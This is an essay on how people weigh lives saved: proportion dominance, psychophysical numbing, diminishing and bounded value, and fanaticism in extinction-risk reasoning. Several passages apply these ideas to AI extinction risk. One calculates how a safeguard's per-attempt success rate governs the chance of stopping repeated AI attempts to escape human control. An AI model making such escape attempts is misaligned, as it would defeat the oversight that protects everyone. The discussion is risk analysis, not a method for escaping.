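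A foundation that followed the students' median thresholds would refuse to save 90,000 people from one disease for a sum it would spend to save 9,000 from another. A foundation could reasonably set a higher threshold for a common disease if it could fund only one treatment for each disease, because with so many lives at stake it might want to wait for a better treatment. But the students did not know of any better treatments.

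The same students then learned how many lives each treatment would save and ranked the three. The treatment for the rarest disease would save 10,000 people, or 67 percent of those who would otherwise die. The others would save 15,000 (9 percent) and 20,000 (7 percent). Sixty percent of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved and only 16 percent by the share, while the rest followed neither order consistently. By the median thresholds from the first task, only the treatment for the rarest disease deserved funding, yet most students ranked it last. Most had also demanded more lives for the common diseases in the first task, and the two majorities were large enough that at least a quarter of the students must have done this and then ranked the treatments by number alone. Their thresholds do not seem to have reflected a principle they were prepared to follow.

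### A replication with 4,799 people

The refugee experiments used small groups of students, and a much larger replication has confirmed only one of them. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) collected five datasets from 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Two attempts to repeat the plane experiment succeeded. The effect of camp size, measured by partial eta squared (roughly the proportion of otherwise unexplained variation in answers that a factor accounts for), was 0.55 in the original and 0.62 and 0.24 in the replications.

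Three attempts to repeat the experiment with roads and jobs produced the opposite result. People preferred to save 4,500 refugees in the larger camp, where they made up a smaller share. The reversed effects had sizes of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the original effect, so the attempts did not simply fail to detect a small difference.

Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including how people made the comparisons, their knowledge and ideology, and the priority they gave their own country. One plausible explanation is that the roads and jobs changed the question people were answering. Someone deciding whether to help foreigners or repair roads at home may see a camp of 250,000 as a graver emergency, while someone rating a single plane may conclude from the same figure that the plane can achieve little.

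The replication weakens the defence as an explanation of how people choose. If they generally treated a high share as evidence of a good programme, they should have favoured the small camp in both experiments. The finding that 44 percent of students preferred the smaller camp now deserves little weight, since it comes from 54 people in an experiment whose main result has reversed three times. The result of the plane experiment is much more secure.

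### When the larger share costs lives

In both refugee experiments, the same number of lives could be saved in either camp, so choosing the small camp didn't mean saving fewer people. A person could consistently give priority to the number saved and use the share only to break ties. Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, removed this possibility by asking people to choose between saving 225 of 300 people and saving 230 of 920, so that choosing the larger share meant saving five fewer people.

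Both the number and the share influenced people's preferences, even though they saw the two options together. On reflection, most participants agreed that it was wrong to save a larger share if that meant saving fewer people. People who described themselves as analytical thinkers were less inclined to favour the larger share than people who said they relied on intuition. The majority's judgement does not prove that the choice should depend on the number, but it makes it hard to argue that choosing 225 reflected their considered values.

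In one scenario from Mata's (2016) *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, 100 psychology students had to decide which people to rescue from two burning houses. Some students could save all 10 people in a small house or 10 of the 100 people in a big one. For others, the big house offered 11 of 100. Across three scenarios of this kind, students chose the larger share 62 percent of the time when both options saved the same number of people, but 35 percent of the time when it meant saving one fewer person.

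Mata also gave the students a game in which they drew a ball from one of two trays and won if it was red. A tray with 9 red balls out of 100 has more red balls than a tray with 1 out of 10 but gives a worse chance of winning. Students who had saved fewer people in order to save a larger share were more likely to pick the worse tray, and they had made their rescue decisions faster. They neglected the proportion in the game but gave it too much weight in the rescue, so Mata attributes their choices to a failure to think carefully, not to a general taste for proportions. Among students who could save the same number in either house, choices were unrelated to speed or to mistakes in the game, which fits the idea that preferring the larger share is harmless when it only breaks a tie.

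### When the share carries information

The best case for paying attention to the share is when nobody knows how many lives a programme will save. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) describes an experiment on airport safety in which each student read a single proposal. Students supported a measure that would save 98 percent of 150 people at risk more strongly than one that would save 150 people. Even saving 85 percent, or about 128 people, drew more support than saving 150. Slovic's explanation is that 98 percent is clearly close to the best possible result, while 150 lives is hard to judge without a comparison. A reader could also reasonably infer that equipment with a 98 percent success rate is good, whereas equipment that saves 150 lives might prevent nearly every death or very few.

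The value of this information is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose all patients with some disease die without treatment. Half of all clinics are good and save 60 percent of their patients, and half are poor and save 30 percent. One clinic has saved 6 of its 10 patients, and another has saved 6 of its 20. An official has money to send 100 more patients to one of these two clinics.

A patient is twice as likely to survive at a good clinic as at a poor one (0.6 / 0.3 = 2), and only 0.57 times as likely to die (0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57). For the clinic with 6 survivors and 4 deaths, these factors multiply to odds of about 6.8 to 1 that it is good, or a probability of 87 percent. For the clinic with 6 survivors and 14 deaths, the probability is about 2 percent. The official should therefore expect the first clinic to save about 56 of its next 100 patients and the second to save about 31. The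 share saved is excellent evidence of how the clinics will do next, even though both have saved the same number so far.

Now suppose the official learns that each clinic would save exactly 40 of the 100 new patients, perhaps because the one with the better record would have to hire inexperienced staff. The shares they saved in the past then no longer matter to the decision. A higher past share can be a reason to expect a programme to save more lives, but not once the number it will save is known.

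The refugee experiments resemble the second situation, because the researchers stated the number of lives saved. Respondents may still have doubted what they read, as the Norwegians doubted that an oil spill was certain. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered two possible reasons for doubt. Aid workers with too little water for a huge camp might face a riot, or the people they saved might catch the disease again. In the first experiment, only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, but several of them gave it as a reason to help the larger camp. Both dangers should have been greatest in a large camp that had received little aid, but in the plane experiment students marked down the large camps just as much when other countries were already meeting 93 percent of the need.

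Hidden doubts are also an unlikely explanation because the students responded little to unreliable equipment. A stated 40 percent chance of complete failure reduced the share who would send the plane by four points. An unstated worry about large camps would have to be much more serious than that, or affect people far more strongly, to produce a gap of 34 points.

### Finishing the job

A programme that saves nearly everyone may be worth more because it solves the problem completely. After smallpox was eradicated, countries could stop vaccinating against it, which they could not have done if a few cases had remained. The plane experiment tested this idea by having the plane either raise a camp's water supply from 5 percent of its needs to a slightly or much higher level, or raise it to 95 percent. Students rated the plane's benefit higher when it nearly solved the problem, but the difference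 was only about a quarter of the difference between small and large camps, and nearly solving the problem had no reliable effect on whether they would send the plane. They also favoured the small camp when the plane would bring either camp to 95 percent. So the wish to solve a problem completely explains little of the preference for small camps.

The share can still be a good reason in other cases. Suppose each person with an infectious disease would infect four others if nobody were immune. Once more than three quarters of a population is immune, each case leads on average to less than one new case, and outbreaks die out. In simple models, this herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. In a town of 10,000, 8,000 effective vaccinations would pass the threshold and protect most of the 2,000 unvaccinated people. In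 a city of a million, the same 8,000 vaccinations would protect few people besides those who received them.

An official would be right to prefer the town, other things being equal, because the vaccinations would protect more people there. The benefits of eradicating smallpox likewise include the lives and money saved in later years. Once the official has counted these effects, giving extra weight to the share of victims saved would count them twice.

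The share of victims a programme saves is different from the share of its money that reaches them. A programme that saves a low share may seem wasteful, and donors may feel that their gift does little, even when the money is well used. In the experiment with roads and jobs, both refugee programmes cost about the same and each saved 4,500 people, so neither wasted more than the other.

### Which group do the victims belong to?

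The share of victims saved depends on which group it is measured against. The 4,500 refugees were 41 percent of one camp and 2 percent of the other, but in both cases they were less than half a percent of the million or more Rwandans who had fled to Zaire. An aid agency could improve its apparent success rate by defining the group as the people it had managed to reach.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested how people respond to such boundaries. One road safety programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a highway interchange, and another would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Of the people who compared the programmes directly, 51 percent thought the first more important, 7 percent favoured the second and 41 percent considered them equal. The preference was just as common among people who had rated the programmes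 separately, so many people hold it knowingly.

Jenni and Loewenstein mention a possible justification. If 25 people will die in a group of 100, each member faces a 25 percent risk, but in a group of 50,000 each faces a risk of 0.05 percent. Some philosophers hold that it is unfair for a few people to bear a large risk, which would be a reason to help a small group first. But this reason concerns the share of a group that is in danger, not the share that a programme can save. It does not support the students who sent the plane to the small camp, because the victims in both camps would die without clean water.

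The concentration of risk is also a poor general guide, since almost any danger can be described as concentrated. Jenni and Loewenstein ask readers to imagine two diseases that each kill a tenth of the population. Only that tenth is susceptible to the first disease, while everyone is susceptible to the second. They argue that it probably makes no sense to treat these diseases differently. They allow that some boundaries may matter, as when a disease kills a whole family or many people in a small area. The survivors may then lose everyone they depended on, which is a further harm however a researcher words the question.

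### Cutting a risk in half

The same problem arises when a programme reduces the probability of a disaster. If the programme lowers the risk from *p₀* to *p₁*, the absolute reduction is *p₀* − *p₁*, and the relative reduction is (*p₀* − *p₁*)/*p₀*, the share of the original risk removed. The expected number of lives saved is the absolute reduction multiplied by the number of people the disaster would kill, so it cannot be calculated from the relative reduction without also knowing the original risk.

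Percentages can mislead in the other direction too. In 1993, a parasite in Milwaukee's water made many people ill. The treatment plants had been removing about 99 percent of the parasites, and the next year the city allocated $89 million for improvements that included raising the rate to 99.999 percent. Only the parasites that get through make people ill, and the upgrade would cut them from 1 percent of the total to 0.001 percent, a thousandfold reduction. Bartels, however, cites this as a case in which people paid a great deal to solve a problem completely although the absolute improvement was small. Whether the upgrade was worth $89 million depends on how many illnesses and deaths it would prevent, which can't be worked out from the percentages alone.

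Human extinction is an unusual case because it threatens everyone alive. A programme that was certain to prevent it would save 100 percent of those at risk, and proportion dominance would therefore favour it over rescuing part of a population. But a programme that saved all 200 inhabitants of a threatened village would also save 100 percent of those at risk. A person who looked only at the share would see no difference between saving the village and saving eight billion people, so the share cannot be what makes either rescue valuable.

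If AI might cause extinction, a realistic policy could at most lower the probability, and people may judge the policy by the share of the risk it removes. The table applies the calculation to three hypothetical policies, counting only the eight billion people alive today.

| Risk of extinction | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 0 | 100% | 0.1 percentage points | 8 million |
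| From 2% to 1% | 50% | 1 percentage point | 80 million |
| From 20% to 18% | 10% | 2 percentage points | 160 million |

Judged by relative reduction, the best of the three policies is the one that eliminates a 0.1 percent risk, although it saves a twentieth as many lives in expectation as the one that cuts a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. The ranking also depends on whether one measures the chance of extinction or the chance of survival. Cutting a risk from 2 to 1 percent halves the chance of extinction but raises the chance of survival from 98 to 99 percent, a relative increase of only about 1 percent. Cutting a risk from 20 to 18 percent lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth and raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent, a relative increase of 2.5 percent. The absolute change each policy makes is the same size whichever chance one measures.

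A developer could also make a safety measure look better by dividing the risk into parts. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and one kind of failure accounts for half a percentage point of that. A measure that prevents this failure removes 100 percent of one risk but 5 percent of the total. Both figures are correct, and the measure saves 40 million lives in expectation whichever one the developer reports.

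The relative reduction is still useful when people disagree about the original risk. If researchers had good evidence that a technique would halve the chance of extinction, someone who put that chance at 1 percent could infer a reduction of half a percentage point, and someone who put it at 20 percent could infer a reduction of ten points. Policies that apply to the same risk also rank in the same order whether we compare their relative or absolute reductions. But it is a mistake to compare relative reductions across risks of different sizes.

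The risk of extinction makes it more reasonable, in one way, to want to eliminate a threat completely. An AI system might make ten attempts to escape human control, where a single success would kill everyone. If the attempts are independent, a safeguard that stops each one with a probability of 90 percent has about a 35 percent chance of stopping all ten. Raising the rate to 99 percent increases that chance to about 90 percent. At a rate of 50 percent, the safeguard is far less than half as good as a perfect one, because it has only about a one in a thousand chance of stopping all ten. The attempts might not be independent, since a method that gets past the safeguard once may do so again, but a few percentage points near the top can still matter more than a large improvement lower down.

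## Can each further life saved be worth less than the one before?

A person can respond weakly to numbers without thinking about shares, because they may feel that the thousandth life saved adds less than the first. Economists call this diminishing marginal value and consider it normal for most goods. A second umbrella, for example, is worth less to its owner than the first. If the same were true of lives saved, someone could offer little more for a much larger rescue without making a mistake.

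### From brightness to death tolls

The evidence for such a pattern comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it exceeds a certain percentage of the original. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 would need about 1,020 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. S. S. Stevens later showed that many sensations follow a power function. Dickert and colleagues use the same kind of formula for the response to victims, *R = X × N^b*. For sensations too, the exponent *b* is usually below 1. In some studies of brightness it is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks twice as bright.

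Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call the pattern psychophysical numbing when it applies to lives. They distinguish it from psychic numbing, Robert Jay Lifton's term for the emotional shutdown of people such as Hiroshima survivors. Psychic numbing can help rescue workers keep going, but psychophysical numbing is more like a limit of perception and may only make decisions worse.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe a study of war deaths by Summers, Slovic, Hine and Zuliani, written for *Collective Violence* (Summers and Markusen, 1999). When people judged the size of death tolls from wars, *b* was 0.32. At that value, a war with twice as many deaths seems about 25 percent larger, and a war with nine times as many seems about twice as large. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write that it seemed three times as large, which is inconsistent with 0.32 because it would require a *b* of 0.5.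 Either value would mean strong numbing.

When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, *b* rose to 0.99, which is almost a straight line. Smaller numbers alone cannot explain the change, because a power function has the same exponent at every scale. Dividing every death toll by 1,000 days would leave *b* at 0.32. Wars differ in length, which complicates the comparison, and participants judged how large the losses were, not how much preventing them would be worth. But if a change of wording can almost remove the curve, the curve probably does not reflect a settled belief that each additional death matters less.

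Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included a similar curve in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people make risky decisions. Its value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss has less effect the farther it lies from that point. For a disaster, the reference point may be zero deaths. Suppose the badness of a disaster equals the square root of the number of people it kills. Reducing deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 then lowers the badness by √2,000 − √1,000, or about 13.1. Reducing them from 99,000 to 98,000 lowers it by only about 1.6, although this also saves 1,000 people.

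The psychologist Christopher Olivola argues in the British Academy Review (2010) that people judge a death toll by its rank among the tolls they remember, so the curve depends on the news they have heard. Suppose someone remembers 100 disasters, 20 of which killed between 10 and 20 people. If the toll of a new disaster rises from 10 to 20, it overtakes those 20 disasters. If it rises from 1,000 to 1,010, it may overtake none. Because small disasters are much more common than large ones, the response flattens as tolls grow.

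Olivola and Namika Sagara tested this account in four countries. Sensitivity fell faster in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. If the account is right, the curve is a poor guide to what lives are worth, because the value of a stranger's life does not depend on how many disasters the donor has read about.

People also tend to reject the curve when they see it drawn. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people in Vienna to imagine distributing up to 5,000 euros in a village short of food. About three quarters chose a plan in which the money rose in a straight line with the number of people in need. The rest chose one that flattened, and nobody chose one in which the money fell as need grew. Yet about two thirds of those who answered a later question preferred saving 102 of 115 people to saving 105 of 247. The study is small, but it suggests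 that people can make choices consistent with the curve without accepting it as a principle.

### Parks, nurses and spare money

The curve could still be justified by a reason that people did not have in mind. Whether such a reason exists depends on what is supposed to diminish.

Existence value is the value people place on something existing even if they never expect to see or use it. Rollins and Lyke (1997) studied it in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values* by asking Canadians about new national parks in the far north. Biologists had divided Canada into 39 natural regions, 10 of which had no national park. Respondents voted on whether to create one, two, four or all ten of the missing parks in return for a one-time tax. Only 3 percent of those who voted in favour thought they might ever visit.

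| Parks created | Estimated willingness to pay (Canadian dollars) | Added by each further park |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $114.66 | $114.66 |
| 2 | $147.17 | $32.51 |
| 4 | $211.33 | $32.08 |
| 10 | $212.45 | $0.19 |

These figures come from a postal survey. In a telephone survey, willingness to pay rose more between four and ten parks, from $244 to $279, but the increase was not statistically significant. Rollins and Lyke considered whether people offered so little for the last six parks because the information pack described only the first four in detail. They found no sign of this, since people who read no descriptions offered about the same for ten parks as people who read all four.

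Rollins and Lyke conclude that surveys disagree about scope insensitivity partly because they test different parts of one curve. A survey comparing one park with two would find a clear response, while a survey comparing eight with nine might find none. They suggest that the bird study tested the flat part of the curve. This is hard to believe, because people would have to be nearly satisfied by the smallest programme, which saved only about one in 4,000 of the region's waterfowl. Diamond's argument about the lakes also applies, since each further bird lost from a large flock should matter more than the one before.

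Their explanation is more plausible for parks and species. Someone who wants cranes to exist gets most of what they want once there are enough cranes to breed reliably. They can reasonably pay a great deal to save the first few hundred and much less to add another thousand.

People can also be valuable because they are useful to others, and this instrumental value often diminishes too. A town with no nurses gains more from its first nurse than from its twentieth. Dickert and colleagues mention a group that needs a certain number of members to survive. The value of saving members might rise steeply until the group reaches that number, then level off. A rescuer who cared only about keeping the town's hospital open could stop caring about further nurses once enough were safe, even though those still in danger would have as much to lose as before.

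Money diminishes in a different way, because it is the payer's remaining dollars that become more valuable. Rollins and Lyke define the most a household would pay, *W*, by the equation

*U(I − W, y) = U(I, 0)*

where *U* is the household's wellbeing, *I* is its income and *y* is the number of parks. At *W*, the household is exactly as well off with the parks and less money as it was with no parks and all its money. The extra payment for one more park equals the value of that park divided by the value of a dollar to the household. As payments grow, the household has less left and each dollar matters more, so the extra payment shrinks even if every park is equally valuable.

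The same applies to lives, but only when the sums are large. Suppose a household with an income of $50,000 would pay $5 to save one stranger, values every stranger equally, and gets the same benefit from any given percentage increase in its income. It would pay about $498 to save 100 strangers, only $2 less than $5 for each. To save 10,000, it would pay about $31,600 instead of $50,000. Each further stranger adds less to the amount it would pay because it has less money left, not because it values that stranger less.

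Aid agencies have a related reason to spend less per victim in larger disasters, because some costs do not grow with the number of people in need. One well may serve a hundred people or a thousand. Dickert and colleagues compare two disasters of 2010. The earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, while the floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. Haiti received about nine times as much aid per affected person. Lower costs per person in Pakistan could justify part of such a gap, but that would not mean each Pakistani mattered less.

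Saving other people doesn't reduce the value of a life to the person living it, which is what matters most to a potential victim. If 200,000 people are in danger, each stands to lose their own future, just as they would if nobody else were at risk. Nobody is the 200,000th victim in a sense that could make their life worth less. A square-root rule spreads the reduction over everyone, so the average value of a life saved is 0.1 in a rescue of 100 people and 0.01 in a rescue of 10,000. Slovic (2024) argues in *Valuing life* that the curve exposes "profound incoherence" because people protect a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk but value it less in a larger tragedy.

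### One rescue or ten?

The curve also gives the same lives different total values depending on how they are grouped into rescues. If the value of a rescue is the square root of the number of people saved, saving 1,000 people in one rescue scores 31.6, saving them in ten rescues of 100 scores 100, and saving them one at a time scores 1,000. A charity that saved 100 people in each of ten villages could therefore more than triple its score by reporting each village as a separate rescue.

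The result is worse when the grouping affects a choice. By the same rule, a single disaster that kills 9,000 people has a badness of 94.9, while ten disasters that each kill 100 people have a combined badness of 100. A government that followed the rule would allow 9,000 deaths in one disaster to prevent 1,000 deaths spread across ten smaller ones.

Changing the exponent does not remove the problem. Suppose the value of saving two groups together must always equal the sum of their separate values, and the same rule applies to groups of every size. Then the value must be proportional to the number of people saved, so saving two people is worth twice as much as saving one, and saving three is worth three times as much.

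The order of a rescue causes a similar problem. Suppose 400 people are in danger and four boats save 100 each. If we count lives saved, the first boat scores 10 and the last scores 2.7. If we count deaths remaining, the first boat scores 2.7 and the last scores 10, because it brings the toll to zero. So in the same rescue, each further life is worth less than the one before by the first method and more by the second. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues object that the value of saving 100 people should not depend on whether they are rescued first or last.

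### What it costs to keep the curve

A defender can avoid the grouping problem by applying the curve once, to all deaths everywhere, so that dividing a rescue into ten parts doesn't change its total value. But about 60 million people die each year. On a square-root curve that starts from zero deaths, the slope is almost constant near 60 million, so preventing 200,000 deaths is almost exactly 100 times as valuable as preventing 2,000. The theory is now consistent, but it no longer supports a flat response to any ordinary disaster. It also makes the value of saving a child today depend on how many strangers die elsewhere this year, and the defender must explain why the count covers a year and not a decade or all of history.

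Another option is to treat each disaster as a unit, as people do when they speak of a war or an earthquake. This preserves the flat response but needs a principled way to draw the boundaries between disasters. A pandemic could be one disaster or a separate disaster in every country, and the study of war deaths shows how much people's judgments can change when researchers divide a war into days. Even with clear boundaries, the strength of a person's claim to help would depend on how many others the same disaster threatened. Suppose a fire threatens one person and an earthquake threatens 10,000. Under the square-root rule, saving 199 people from the earthquake scores √10,000 − √9,801 = 1, the same as saving the one person from the fire, so a rescuer should be indifferent between the two.

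Both objections assume that the value of saving a person is independent of what happens to others. The best reply is that this is often false, because survivors may lose everyone they depended on. Dickert and colleagues concede that the preference for the smaller refugee camp could in theory make sense if participants thought the deaths would threaten the camp's survival as a community.

However, these connections between lives usually make additional deaths worse. When one villager dies, the others can comfort the family and bring in the harvest, but if the last able adult dies, the children may not survive. To support a flat response, a defender needs connections that make each further death matter less, and these are hard to find among strangers in a large population. The defender could insist that a death matters less because many others have died, whatever the effects. That view is consistent,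 but it implies that an earthquake victim's life is worth less because their neighbours are also dying.

One can defend some small offers without claiming that each further life is worth less. Donors may have limited money, or may care more about whether a species exists than about its numbers. But a government cannot cite either reason for treating the second 100,000 deaths as less bad than the first.

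### Counting from the first death or the last survivor

At the scale of extinction, it matters a great deal what "diminishing" means. Suppose an AI disaster could kill either a tenth of the world's eight billion people or all of them. The table compares a straight line with two square-root curves, one based on the number of deaths and the other on the number of people still alive. It leaves out later generations.

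| What determines value | Share of the total loss from the first tenth of deaths | Share of the total loss from the last tenth of deaths | Extinction compared with losing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each life equally | 10% | 10% | 10 times as bad |
| Square root of deaths | 32% | 5% | 3.2 times as bad |
| Square root of survivors | 5% | 32% | 19.5 times as bad |

Numbing makes a disaster seem bad in proportion to the square root of the number of deaths, so extinction seems only about three times as bad as a disaster that kills a tenth as many people. But the good reasons for diminishing value concern things that exist, such as cranes, parks and working hospitals, so they support a value that grows with the square root of the number that survive. Someone who values humanity's existence in the same way should consider the last deaths the worst. Diminishing existence value therefore makes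 extinction more than ten times as bad as a disaster that kills a tenth as many, whether or not the value of a population also has an upper limit.

Slovic now worries about nuclear war, where the numbers have already approached this scale. Citing the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, he says that the expected death toll of the American nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. Hydrogen bombs had replaced atomic bombs because they were cheaper and more powerful, and according to Ellsberg nobody had judged the extra deaths necessary. With the exponent of 0.32 from the study of war deaths, this thirteenfold increase would feel like little more than a doubling. This history does not prove that numbing caused the planners' indifference, since they had military and financial reasons for the change. Slovic argues that deterrence relies on leaders acting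 rationally, that common errors of judgment make it more likely to fail, and that governments need to apply research on those errors to decisions about nuclear war.

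## Would a limit on total value make preventing extinction less important?

Value that grows more and more slowly may also be bounded, meaning that a population's value can rise as more people live but can never pass a fixed limit. Such a limit could weaken the case for spending heavily to prevent human extinction, because much of that case rests on the vast number of people who might live in later centuries. Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that early extinction looks enormously bad if we judge outcomes by the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, but that this is less clear on some other views.

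### Populations in which extra people add less

On the total view, a population twice as large and equally happy is twice as good. This view implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Judging populations by average wellbeing avoids this, but it implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse whenever other people are happier on average.

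Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles on which extra people have more value when the population is small than when it is large, even apart from their effects on everyone else. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng developed a similar view in 1989. A simple version of such a variable-value view is

*V = A × f(N)*, with *f(N) = s(1 − e^(−N/s))*

where *A* is average wellbeing, *N* is the number of people and *s* sets how soon the curve flattens. While *N* is small compared with *s*, *f(N)* is close to *N*, so *V* is close to total wellbeing. When *N* is large, *f(N)* approaches *s*, and only the average still matters.

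This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If *s* is 4 billion, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 score about 367 billion, while people with a wellbeing of 1 cannot score more than 4 billion, however many there are. But Spears and Stefánsson (2021) found that, under realistic assumptions about the size and wellbeing of the world's population over time, variable-value views have other implications that should seem just as repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion. Avoiding repugnant conclusions is therefore a weak reason to accept a ceiling.

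### The last billion people

Suppose that everyone is equally well off and that the value of having *N* billion people alive is 1 − e^(−N/4). The limit is 1, and today's eight billion people have a value of about 0.86. The table shows how much value is lost as the population falls, and compares this with numbing, which applies the same curve to the number of dead.

| Population falls | Loss if the curve applies to the living | Loss if the curve applies to the dead |
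|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 7 billion | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| From 5 to 4 billion | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| From 4 to 3 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| From 1 billion to 0 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The final deaths are the worst, as with the square-root curve for survivors. Extinction is about 22 times as bad as losing the first billion people, compared with 8 times if each life counts equally and about 4 times with numbing.

The example counts people alive at one time. Population views usually count everyone who ever lives, so they still count a person who dies today. On these views, extinction is bad because it shortens the lives of the people it kills and prevents later generations from existing.

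### How much can later generations add?

In the example, the people alive today already bring total value to 86 percent of the ceiling. All later generations together could add at most the remaining 14 percent, which is 16 percent of the value of the people alive now. Most of the value of preventing extinction would then come from saving the present population.

But a ceiling can be much higher than that. Let *K* be the ceiling divided by the value of today's eight billion lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by *p* is then worth at most *p × K × 8 billion* lives.

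| Ceiling compared with today's lives (*K*) | Most that a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk can be worth |
|---|---|
| 1 (later generations add nothing) | 8,000 lives |
| 10 | 80,000 lives |
| 1,000 | 8 million lives |
| 1 million | 8 billion lives |

These are upper limits because humanity might survive one danger and still fall far short of the ceiling. Human extinction might also leave some of the future's value intact. Greaves points out that an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of beings with good lives.

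Whether it is better to reduce the risk of extinction or to save people now can depend on how high the limit is. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percent might then be a hundred times as important as saving a million people. If total value is limited to 1,000 times the value of today's lives, the same cut is worth at most 80,000 lives, so saving the million people would be better. The cut could be better only if the limit were more than 12,500 times the value of today's lives.

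The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each generation or to history as a whole. If the curve is applied to each generation separately and the results are added together, more people in one century would add less and less value, but a thousand further generations like ours would add a thousand times the value of the present one. To make extinction much less important, a defender of bounded value has to explain why each further generation would add less value when history is already long. That is harder to believe than that each further person would add less value when the planet is already crowded.

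### Tiny chances of enormous value

A stronger reason to accept a ceiling is that, without one, maximising expected value implies fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. A gamble with probability *p* of winning a prize beats a sure good worth *v* if the prize is worth more than *v/p*, and without a ceiling some prize is always large enough.

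*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000. A malaria charity would certainly save one life with it. A research project on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, would have a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value would favour the research even if the chance were one in 10^100, which most people find absurd.

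A ceiling on total value rules out giving up a certain benefit of value *v* for a probability *p* of a much better future when *p* times the ceiling is less than *v*. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the value of today's lives, a chance of less than one in a thousand of any future, however long and happy, could not justify giving up the certain rescue of everyone alive.

A limit on utility can lead to the same result even if value has no limit. In expected utility theory, people rank gambles by the average of a utility *u*, and *u* may have an upper limit even if value keeps growing. Someone with bounded utility is in effect extremely averse to risk. They could agree that extinction is as bad as the total view implies, yet give limited weight to reducing its probability.

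Either kind of bound has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10^21.

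A person with bounded utility stops trading early. If the utility of *Y* years is 1 − e^(−Y/100), it is best to make three trades and keep a 99.7 percent chance of 1,000 years. This person would refuse a 99.6 percent chance of 10,000 years or of any longer life. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they call the willingness to make all the trades recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. They prove that anyone who avoids both must reject the principle that if one gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

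Recklessness has problems beyond the devil's final ticket. On weak further assumptions, anyone who thinks that even a tiny chance of a large enough finite good beats a sure good must think the same about any chance of an infinite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they were reckless they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, and keep doing so even as their hopes faded.

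Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, many people thought that an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This finding is a good reason to doubt a quick reaction to the positronium research. But people who are bad at judging small probabilities may also be bad at judging enormous prizes, so the same doubt applies to their attraction to each of the devil's trades.

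### The argument from two islands

Kowalczyk argues for a form of fanaticism limited to rescues. In one example, a volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it goes there, but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large one. Kowalczyk argues that the captain should head for the large island because the expected number of people saved is higher, at 4/3 rather than 1.

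The argument starts with a case in which the captain does not know which of the five people is on which island. Each person has a one in five chance of being on the small island, so going there gives everyone a 3/15 chance of survival. Going to the large island gives everyone a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance. This is better for everyone, so the captain should go to the large island. Learning who is where should not change this, because it does not matter morally who the survivors are. Whether the sea is calm or stormy, each choice saves the same number of people as before.

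The same reasoning works for any numbers. If there are *n* people on the small island and *m* on the large one, and the boat has a probability *p* of reaching the large one, then heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance of survival whenever *pm* is greater than *n*. However small *p* is, a large enough *m* meets this condition. Each person stands to gain the same thing in every case, their own survival, so nobody has to trade a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a bigger one.

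For ordinary rescues, a ceiling on the value of the population gives the same answer as no ceiling, because the curve in the earlier example is almost perfectly straight across a difference of four people in eight billion. The answers differ only when the numbers are large enough for the curve to bend. Suppose that the only people left are one billion on a small continent and four billion on a large one. Saving the one billion for certain has a value of 0.221, while a one in three chance of saving the four billion has an expected value of 0.632 / 3, or 0.211. On the bounded view, it is therefore better to go to the small continent, although going to the large one would save more people in expectation.

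Many people would agree with that choice, because the gamble brings a two in three chance of human extinction. Kowalczyk's principle about better chances concerns only whether each person survives, so it gives no weight to whether humanity continues. Still, a defender of the ceiling has to accept the same kind of choice when humanity is safe, if enough people are at risk.

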